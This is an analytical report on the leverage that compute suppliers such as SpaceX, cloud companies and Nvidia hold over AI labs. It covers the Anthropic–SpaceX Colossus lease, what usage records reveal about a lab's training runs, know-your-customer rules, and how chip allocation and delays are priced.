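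Losing training capacity takes longer to affect a lab's revenue, because its existing models keep earning money while the next one is delayed. If a training run needs 90 days on 200,000 chips and the lab loses half of them, the run takes about 180 days, assuming the remaining chips work as efficiently. The delay hurts revenue when competitors release better models. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter (still 45 percent over three months) with a period when customers found its models less impressive than its rivals'.

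A lab that loses only part of its compute can choose which work to cut. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, against $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. These figures don't correspond exactly to numbers of chips, but they suggest that Anthropic could lose a large part of its capacity and keep serving customers by taking machines away from research. So a supplier with a modest share of a lab's compute can delay the lab's next model much more easily than it can stop the lab's revenue. A supplier could still cause an outage by acting without warning, because moving work to other machines takes time.

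### What moving to another supplier requires

Anthropic has plenty of money for an emergency move, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, but it might not find enough idle chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company was short of compute because it had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Customers complained about limits on their use of Claude. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble to sign deals with SpaceX, Google and others.

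The Colossus lease also shows how fast a lab can move into an existing data center. Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, and SpaceX was to hand over all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, within the month. Anthropic was able to raise its customers' usage limits right away because SpaceX had a large data center to spare. If SpaceX had evicted Anthropic that summer, Anthropic would have needed another company with a large data center to spare to replace the capacity as quickly.

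Model weights are the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in 80 seconds. Training data, logs and old checkpoints take up far more room. SpaceX's filing mentions "exabyte-scale storage" for Anthropic's machines. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and moving one out within 90 days would take a continuous transfer of about one terabit per second, roughly a thousand times the speed of a fast home connection. A lab in a hurry would leave most of this data behind and copy only what it couldn't replace.

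Changing to another kind of chip takes longer than copying files. Labs program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium need different software. A model's weights carry over because they are only numbers, but engineers have to rewrite and tune the code that spreads the model over thousands of chips, then check that its answers are as good as before. This can take months for a lab that has never used the new chips. Anthropic already runs Claude on all three kinds, so it has done much of this work. Moving from SpaceX's Nvidia chips to another supplier's Nvidia chips would need little rewriting.

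The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. That equals two and a half to four months of rent at the original rate. The lease has since grown, and the rent is now about two and a half times the original. If moving costs grew in proportion, a move would now cost about $7 billion to $12 billion.

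### The Colossus lease

SpaceX's AI business built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its AI model, Grok. By the spring of 2026 it had moved training to the larger Colossus 2. Grok had too few users to fill the older site. Axios cites a report that the company was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, though it is unclear how much of this was due to low demand. SpaceX also had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

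In February, Musk called Anthropic "evil". After the data center deal in May, he wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior members of its team and was impressed by what they did to make Claude good for humanity. He then added the condition that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity", according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

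Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, points out that the condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. SpaceX's summary of the agreements doesn't mention the condition either, but it does say that the arrangement allows "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed in the future".

SpaceX's filing and Elon Musk's later account differ on the length of Anthropic's lease. The filing, published on May 20, described a deal under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total for the full three years in its headline. A week later Musk wrote that SpaceX had made no such long commitment. The Next Web's *Musk walks back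 the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he described a base lease of 180 days with a 90-day right to cancel, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. "We won't leave them hanging and will provide a reasonable off-ramp," he wrote, but SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce.

SpaceX then revised the filing. Robonomics compares the two versions and finds that the new one allows notice only "after the initial three-month period". Three months plus the 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk's description matched the filing. Without a new agreement, the deal would end by May 2029 at the latest, and only the first 180 days were guaranteed to either company. On this reading, The Next Web was wrong to say that the 90 days came after the 180.

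The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed the agreements themselves. SpaceX argued that its business did not depend substantially on them, because it "would easily" find other customers for the capacity and either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't check whether Musk's condition about harm has any legal force.

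The companies have since changed the terms. Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements that run into 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion. Payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Monthly payment | When either side may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice |
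| June | SpaceX's revised filing | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice after three months |
| October 26 | Anthropic's filing | About $3.1 billion from December | On 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic's updated filing of November 10 keeps the $120.5 billion limit and the 90-day notice. As of early December 2026, the lease is in force and SpaceX is due to finish delivering the capacity this month, but neither company can yet cancel on notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest such exits would come in early April and at the end of May 2027. Under the June terms, one of the companies could have left by early November.

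If Musk's condition about harm is in the contract, it matters most during these protected months, when SpaceX may have no other way to end the lease early. After that, SpaceX can end the lease for any reason with 90 days' notice.

The change gave Anthropic a few more months of security but made it far more dependent on SpaceX. The $3.1 billion a month is about 50% more than the roughly $2 billion a month that Anthropic spent on serving customers and on research computing in the first half of the year. In November, reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

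### What a cutoff would cost the supplier

Anthropic provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that SpaceX's report names only a "Customer B", which a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg was Anthropic. Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, and SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit in the same quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the two companies' combined share at more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That fits the payments due from December, when Anthropic and Google would together pay about $12 billion a quarter. SpaceX's revenue from everything else was less than $10 billion in the third quarter.

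If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, SpaceX would lose this money only until it found another tenant. Suppose the machines stood empty for two months and SpaceX then rented them out for 20 percent less. Over a year, it would lose $6.2 billion from the empty months and another $6.2 billion from the lower price, together a third of the rent it would otherwise have received. That total is close to the upper end of what an emergency move might now cost Anthropic, though both figures are rough guesses and Anthropic would also lose customers.

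Market conditions affect how easily SpaceX and Anthropic could replace each other. In June, SpaceX could point to a shortage of compute and expect to replace Anthropic easily. By December 4, there were price cuts and worries about a glut of chips, according to a brief report by Shaw (2026), *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal*. A glut would make it harder for SpaceX to find another customer and easier for Anthropic to find another supplier. However, Stanciuc reports that lenders were pulling back from neoclouds in October, which could leave fewer new data centers for a lab that loses its supplier.

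SpaceX could use the machines for Grok instead, as Musk has said it might. But Colossus 1 would be awkward for SpaceX to use, because it had trouble connecting the site to its others. SpaceX also had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027. If it builds even half of that, it will have little need for Anthropic's share. It might still want to slow down a competitor, in which case the difficulty of using the site would hardly matter.

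A supplier that cuts off one lab risks losing other customers. Google can end its own lease from SpaceX on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so if SpaceX evicted Anthropic over a disagreement, Google could leave in the spring. SpaceX has already seen how customers react to short notice in a much smaller matter, when its AI unit gave developers two weeks' warning in May before shutting down several Grok models. Willison quotes one developer who had just spent time and money moving a project to one of them: "I will never depend on one of your products again."

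Some suppliers have a further reason to keep a lab running because they own part of it. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, so either would damage its own investment by cutting Anthropic off. Google also reportedly owns about 6 percent of SpaceX, so it has a financial interest in both Anthropic and SpaceX and in the rent that one pays the other. Such a stake makes a sudden cutoff less likely, but it might also give the investor another way to pressure the lab.

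### Why a threat can work without a cutoff

A supplier loses nothing by threatening a cutoff if the lab gives in. Suppose Anthropic wanted to publish something that would anger Musk, and believed that doing so would raise the chance of losing the lease by 5 percentage points. With moving costs of $4 billion, the middle of PitchBook's range, the expected cost of publishing would be $200 million. Anthropic might stay quiet even though it thought a cutoff very unlikely and nobody had mentioned one, and outsiders would see a lease running normally.

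For this to happen, the lab has to believe that the supplier might really act, even though acting would be expensive. Musk's reputation makes that easier to believe. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of surviving two years and tied the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. "It's less about the actual provision," Munster said, than about who was running it. Musk called the lab evil in February and admired it in May, so the lab can't safely ignore his threats just because carrying them out would lose him money, as it could with a predictable supplier that cared only about its rent.

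There is no public evidence that Anthropic has changed its research or its public positions to please SpaceX. But Musk questioned its senior staff about their work before he agreed to the lease, which suppliers rarely do. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Such plans weaken a supplier's threat even if the lab never uses them, because it would have less to lose.

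Anthropic can also threaten to leave, since either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice and SpaceX would have trouble finding another customer willing to pay $3.1 billion a month. A smaller lab doesn't have this protection. Reflection AI, a startup that also rents from SpaceX, pays $150 million a month, about a twentieth as much as Anthropic. SpaceX could lose Reflection AI without much financial harm, while Reflection AI would have to find another supplier or stop work. Most labs that a government might fund would be closer to Reflection AI's position than to Anthropic's.

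## What a supplier can learn about a lab's work

Before the lease began, Musk had to ask Anthropic's staff about their work. SpaceX can now learn a good deal about it from usage records, because computing providers track who uses their machines and how heavily in order to send bills and repair faults. The lease is unpublished, so outsiders don't know what it lets SpaceX do with this information.

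### What the records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* surveys what information compute providers collect, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Names, billing address, bank or card details, times and places of access | Yes |
| Rental | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, because the bill depends on it |
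| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | Usually not, though the files may be on its disks |

The rental records are the most reliable, since the provider owns the machines and meters them itself. The provider can also learn much from the power and network records, because training and inference use a data center differently. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy fairly steadily for weeks. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little data to or from the internet. Inference involves continuous outside traffic, which generally rises and falls with the time of day.

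A provider can therefore often tell when a large run starts and ends. If the power draw at Colossus 1 stayed near its limit day and night for ten weeks and then dropped, SpaceX could reasonably guess that Anthropic had finished training a model and might release it within months. Knowing this before the public did would be useful to SpaceX, since Grok competes with Claude.

### Estimating the size of a training run

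A provider can estimate how many operations a customer's chips performed by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, their utilization and the time they ran. *Utilization* is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Take a customer that rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days and achieves 34 percent utilization. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

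60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the same number of chips, days and utilization to illustrate a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. At the H100's rated speed, about 38,000 chips would have been enough for such a run.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its own bills, but it may have to guess the utilization and the arithmetic precision. If utilization was 50 percent, the total rises to 2.3 × 10²⁶. If the lab also used 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast, the total could be twice that. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two or three, it is good enough to distinguish a frontier training run from a small one.

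It is also only an upper limit on the size of any single run on those machines, since the lab may have split the time among several models and hundreds of small experiments. It leaves out everything the lab does elsewhere. Each of Anthropic's suppliers sees only its own part, although at the end of 2025 Amazon could have observed a large share of the total from its Indiana campus alone.

### What the records don't reveal

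SpaceX could not tell from any of these figures which new idea Anthropic was testing or whether it had worked. The figures also become harder to interpret as methods change. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so a training run can look partly like inference.

Researchers have built programs that classify workloads automatically. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes experiments in which such programs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center. But in most such research, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware. Conditions in a commercial data center are less controlled, and even a 5 percent error rate would mean 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. That might be acceptable for planning maintenance, but it would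 be hard to accept for reporting customers to a regulator.

*Confidential computing*, a feature of Nvidia's H100 and many newer processors, runs a customer's work inside a protected area where the provider can't read the code or data. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and how much power they draw.

A lab that owns its data center has no outside provider to observe it. Google's records of DeepMind's work stay inside Google unless a law requires Google to share them. Monitoring through suppliers therefore reveals much more about labs that rent data centers than about labs whose parent company owns them.

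### Four jobs for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that governments should use what cloud providers know about AI labs, because they now rely largely on what the labs report about themselves. It gives providers four roles. As *securer*, a provider would protect its building and network to prevent theft of the lab's model. As *record keeper*, it would keep records of the lab's identity and chip use, and hand them over when the law required. As *verifier*, it would compare the lab's description of its work with those records and flag any mismatch. If a law required labs to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, the provider could act as *enforcer* by refusing to supply the chips until the lab proved that it had done so.

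Cloud providers already routinely keep records and close accounts. They can probably also check a customer's identity and recognize a very large training run. But they can't confirm which data a lab used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without reading the lab's files. Confidential computing might eventually let a lab prove such a fact without revealing anything else. Ordinary cloud security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against hackers working for a government.

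Someone outside the lab would then have evidence about its largest projects, and that evidence could also help enforce an agreed halt. But a provider with all four roles could both watch a lab and cut it off, the two powers that Farrell and Newman found in the hubs of the world economy. *Governing Through the Cloud* accepts that providers would themselves need supervision. It warns that a provider with close financial ties to a lab might help the lab file false reports, since both gain from fast progress. A provider that competes with the lab would instead be tempted to treat every doubtful case as a violation.

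### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to find out who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting them.

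Under this proposal, the government would set a threshold in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they bill, and would revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would identify the customers above the threshold, keep records, and report any that matched the government's descriptions of high-risk customers. The government could also tell providers to refuse service. Egan and Heim preferred this to a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies, partly because a provider can suspend access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The provider's ability to suspend access also makes renting risky for a lab.

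In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order called for cloud companies to also report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that combined the two requirements (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in that it covered all foreign customers of American cloud companies, however little they rented. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction that they knew could lead a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Being aware of a high probability of this counted as knowing. But the rule did not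 require providers to report on American labs. Under Biden's order, OpenAI and Anthropic were to report their own largest training runs, and nobody was assigned to check those reports against their suppliers' records.

The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign that the department has since completed or withdrawn it. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which had been the basis for the AI reporting duty, but the identity checks were based on an order Trump himself issued in 2021.

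In November 2026 the department chose a different approach. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, or may face restrictions on future chip exports. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule would prevent companies from using remote computing to get around chip restrictions.

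Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the result as much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centers. An operator that wants more American chips now has a strong reason to find out where its customers' parent companies are. But the rule is a condition on chip exports and concerns customers from certain countries, so it is much narrower than the general system Egan and Heim proposed, in which the government would hear about risky customers of any nationality.

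### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

Microsoft has shown publicly how far a cloud provider can investigate a customer using only its own records. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review and announced on September 25, seven weeks after the story appeared, that it had disabled some of the unit's services.

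Microsoft reviewed the Israeli defense ministry's use of its services without opening the ministry's files, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promises to customers.

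The records alone could hardly have exposed the surveillance, because a bill for storage is the same whether the files contain phone calls or weather data. Once someone had made a specific allegation, Microsoft could compare it with what the customer had bought and what its own staff had written about the account. That was enough for Microsoft to act without reading the customer's files or waiting for a court.

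If a former employee claimed that an AI lab had secretly trained a very large model in the spring, the lab's supplier could check whether it had used enough chips at the time. This would be valuable if the lab was hiding something dangerous. But it would also let a hostile supplier act on a doubtful allegation, as long as the lab's bills were consistent with it. To defend itself, the lab might have to reveal the work it wanted to keep confidential.

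### When the supplier is also a competitor or an investor

Microsoft had no product competing with Unit 8200, but cloud companies do compete with AI labs, and some also own shares in them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's relationships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), blacks out most of the names, so readers usually can't tell which company a finding concerns.

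Several of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's core technology, such as its models and training methods. At least one let the companies place employees in each other's teams, which a participant called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. One cloud company also received weekly figures on revenue trends. A document called one partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI labs would need in future years.

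The companies knew that this might cause trouble. One cloud company noted that its partner felt a "competitive threat" from it, and another document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The FTC staff also quote what Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 about what would happen if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He said Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work itself.

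Much of this information reached the cloud companies because the labs had agreed to share it in return for investment, cheaper compute and engineering help. Investors also have a legitimate need to know how their investment is doing, and they benefit when the lab succeeds. But Amazon and Google also build models that compete with Claude, so what they learn as investors could help them as competitors. Anthropic can't take back what their executives have already learned.

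A cloud company can also learn about labs in which it has no investment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run online catalogs where customers can use models from many developers as well as the cloud companies' own. Microsoft's catalog had nearly 1,700 models by May 2024. The FTC staff point out that the owner of a catalog can see which models are popular and with what kinds of business. A developer in the catalog normally knows only its own sales.

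The FTC study covers only three partnerships, its internal documents date from no later than September 2024, and the staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. The contracts have changed since, including Microsoft's with OpenAI in April 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration. Still, the FTC staff read internal documents that outsiders never see, and these show that some cloud companies valued the partnerships partly for what they could learn.

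### One funder with reports from every lab

A government funder can learn even more than a cloud company, because it can make reporting a condition of funding. Suppose five labs share a government computing center and send the funder monthly reports on their experiments, results and plans. The center also gives the funder records of how many chips each lab used and when. The funder can then compare any two labs. Each lab knows only its own work and what the others publish, so it can't make the same comparison even between itself and another lab.

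Suppose that two of the labs have quietly abandoned the same training method, a third is about to spend half its annual budget on that method, and a fourth will finish its largest model in March. Only the funder knows all this. It could save the third lab a great deal of money by telling it that the other two abandoned the method. It could also warn all five labs about a safety problem that two of them had found separately. These are good reasons for a funder to collect reports.

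But if the funder regularly passes on what seems to be working, the five labs will tend to settle on one approach, and the public will have paid five times for much the same research. Officials could also use the reports to favor one lab, for instance by ending a rival's grant shortly before its best result was due. A political faction that gained control of the funding office would get an up-to-date description of every project without infiltrating any of the labs. The labs might also avoid research that the funder would dislike, because they know who reads the reports.

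The funder could ask for less. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that governments could learn about general trends from combined, anonymous statistics, while providers keep the detailed records unless there is a legal reason to release them. Combined statistics hide individual customers better when there are hundreds of them than when there are only five labs. If total use of a shared center doubles in a month and only one lab has announced a large project, it is easy to guess which lab is responsible.

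### Whether contracts and internal barriers are enough

Cloud companies can answer that they have too much to lose by misusing what they know about their customers. They earn most of their money from customers who trust them with confidential information, and many of those customers compete with them in some way. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that providers will not open a customer's data without permission unless they need to keep the machines working or the law requires it. Providers also typically check which employees have looked at customer data and whether they were authorized to.

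Microsoft's review is good evidence for this answer. The company was under heavy public pressure, and opening the files would have been the quickest way to settle the allegation, but by Smith's account it kept to its rule. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from Google, a direct competitor, so they apparently consider the risk acceptable, though with compute so scarce they may have felt they had little choice.

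But these promises mainly protect the content of files. The bills, power readings and account manager's emails belong to the provider, and Microsoft's review shows how much a company can do with such records. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and used those figures in its business decisions. A lab could demand a contract that keeps such information from the supplier's AI researchers, but it would have to trust the supplier to comply, because it cannot know what the supplier's executives discuss in private.

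Confidential computing protects content better than a contract does, since it depends less on the supplier's good behavior. A contract also gives no protection against a government with the legal power to demand the data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

If the government is also the funder, the barrier has to be inside it. The law could bar officials who inspect one lab's work from sharing it with those who decide another lab's grant. Labs would find it even harder to check whether officials obeyed than to check on a cloud company, which at least risks losing customers.

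## Who gets scarce chips and capacity first

A supplier that knows which lab is about to start a large training run may also decide which lab gets the next shipment of chips. Being first in line matters more when supply is short. In May 2026, chips were so scarce that Anthropic was limiting its customers' use of Claude. By December, brokers said some AI developers had rented more servers than they needed. Governments can order suppliers to serve certain customers first, and public computing centers have their own waiting lists, but companies do most of the rationing of AI chips through private contracts.

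### From a factory booking to a lab's cluster

Nvidia has to book production at TSMC many months before a lab can rent its chips from a neocloud. It also has to secure the memory and packaging that turn a processor into a working AI chip. Nvidia's annual reports describe placing orders well ahead of need and paying premiums or deposits to secure supply. The company's blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* attributes its hold on these resources to its scale and long view of demand. A smaller chip designer can't promise TSMC as much business or pay as much in advance, so it may wait longer when packaging is scarce, as it was in 2025.

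Once the chips are made, Nvidia chooses which customers get them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centers that weren't ready. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then builds the chips into racks, and it too has several customers waiting. The neocloud installs the racks and decides which tenant moves in first. Only then can the lab decide how to divide the machines between training and inference.

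| Stage | Who decides who waits | What helps a customer get ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory and packaging | TSMC and the memory makers | Large early orders, deposits |
| Finished chips | Nvidia | Early orders, a data center that is ready, Nvidia's opinion of the buyer |
| Racks | Server makers | Large orders, ready payment |
| Data center | The cloud company | A contract for reserved capacity, or belonging to the same company |

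The lab deals only with the neocloud. If the machines arrive two months late, the neocloud may blame Nvidia, Nvidia may blame a memory shortage, and both may be right.

Labs with more money get priority at nearly every stage. Anthropic has promised to pay Google whether or not it uses the capacity, so Google can order TPUs knowing that someone will pay for them. A startup that pays by the month can't offer that guarantee, and neither can a lab whose funder reviews it every six months, as the Korean ministry does with its teams.

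A lab can also lose its place in line if its building is late. At an Nvidia event in Berlin in October 2026, Huang told industry analyst Nick Patience that Nvidia's systems share a single standard, so if a site is delayed, the company ships the chips somewhere else. This keeps chips from sitting idle, but a lab whose landlord is one month late may have to wait much longer than a month if the next batch already has buyers.

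### A cloud company's own products and its tenants

Cloud companies that make their own AI products have to divide each new data center between those products and their customers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that the company first gave new chips to its own applications, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its own research. Customers of Azure, its cloud business, got the rest. Hood said Azure would have grown faster if it had received all the new chips.

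This is not improper, and customers with reserved capacity can insist on what Microsoft promised them. The shortage mainly affects customers who want more than they reserved. Google faces the same choice between supplying DeepMind and supplying its cloud customers.

A contract can also control where a lab may look for capacity, as OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft show. Microsoft was initially OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, the companies replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a *right of first refusal*, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any additional compute before going to anyone else. This protected Microsoft's sales but did not by itself entitle OpenAI to be served before Microsoft's other customers. At worst, OpenAI could lose time waiting for an answer and then have to start negotiating with another supplier.

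Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and there is no sign that this restored the right. OpenAI can now go straight to another supplier, although it still has a large commitment to Microsoft. The full contracts are private, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Microsoft's own research teams would get the machines first if a data center opened at half its planned size.

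### What a delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the other labs are growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. Imagine two labs that both grow at that rate, except that suppliers deliver everything to the second lab *d* years later than to the first. After *t* years, the first lab has 3^*t* times its starting capacity and the second has 3^(*t* − *d*) times the same amount. The second lab's share of the first lab's capacity is therefore

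3^(*t* − *d*) ÷ 3^*t* = 3^(−*d*)

For a six-month delay, *d* is one half, so the share is 1 divided by the square root of 3, or about 58 percent. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power, by about 4.1 times a year in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The table shows the result for both growth rates.

| Delay on every delivery | Share of the other lab's capacity, if capacity triples each year | Share if it grows 4.1 times a year |
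|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 89% |
| 3 months | 76% | 70% |
| 6 months | 58% | 49% |
| 1 year | 33% | 24% |

These figures apply if growth is steady, both labs keep their old machines running, every delivery to the second lab is equally late, and that lab has no other supplier. A single late shipment would do less harm, because the lab would catch up when it arrived. If half of the lab's capacity came on time from another supplier, a six-month delay on the rest would leave it with 79 percent.

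Suppose the faster lab had OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and tripled that in 2026. It would have 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and a lab six months behind would have 3.3. The difference, 2.4 gigawatts, is more than OpenAI's capacity a year earlier. A training run that took 90 days on all of the faster lab's machines would take about 156 days on all of the slower lab's.

A lab with less compute can make up for some of the shortfall with better methods. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic had 68 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 but was still one of its strongest competitors. A delay of three or four months would produce about the same gap in compute.

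### Nvidia's choices among its buyers

The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang always kept a close eye on how Nvidia divided its chips among its cloud customers.

Competitors have accused Nvidia of using this power against disloyal buyers. In February 2024, Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that people who met with Groq wanted to keep it secret because they feared Nvidia would delay their orders. Ross was trying to win those customers from Nvidia, and he named none of them. He has since joined Nvidia as part of a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology. Nvidia has responded to such complaints by saying that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever product suits them best.

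In late 2026, Nvidia was reportedly also controlling whom its customers could serve. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers for its overseas cloud partners. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

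Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a stricter reported rule, under which cloud companies could lease Nvidia's chips only to customers Nvidia had approved. Nvidia denied pausing the program, but that denial doesn't establish whether the rule existed.

Nvidia has a good reason to ask cloud companies for customer lists, since the American export rule of November 2026 depends on who will use the chips. But the lists also make it easier for Nvidia to single out a lab that gets its chips through cloud companies, as OpenAI mostly does, because it could hold back only the chips intended for that lab. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this to any leading lab.

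Antitrust authorities have been investigating Nvidia for years. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a US Justice Department inquiry that began under President Biden and covers how Nvidia sells its chips, including whether it pressured buyers. France also has an open case. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, counts three Justice Department proceedings that could involve Nvidia, one of them about competition. As of early December 2026, none of these is known to have produced a finding against Nvidia.

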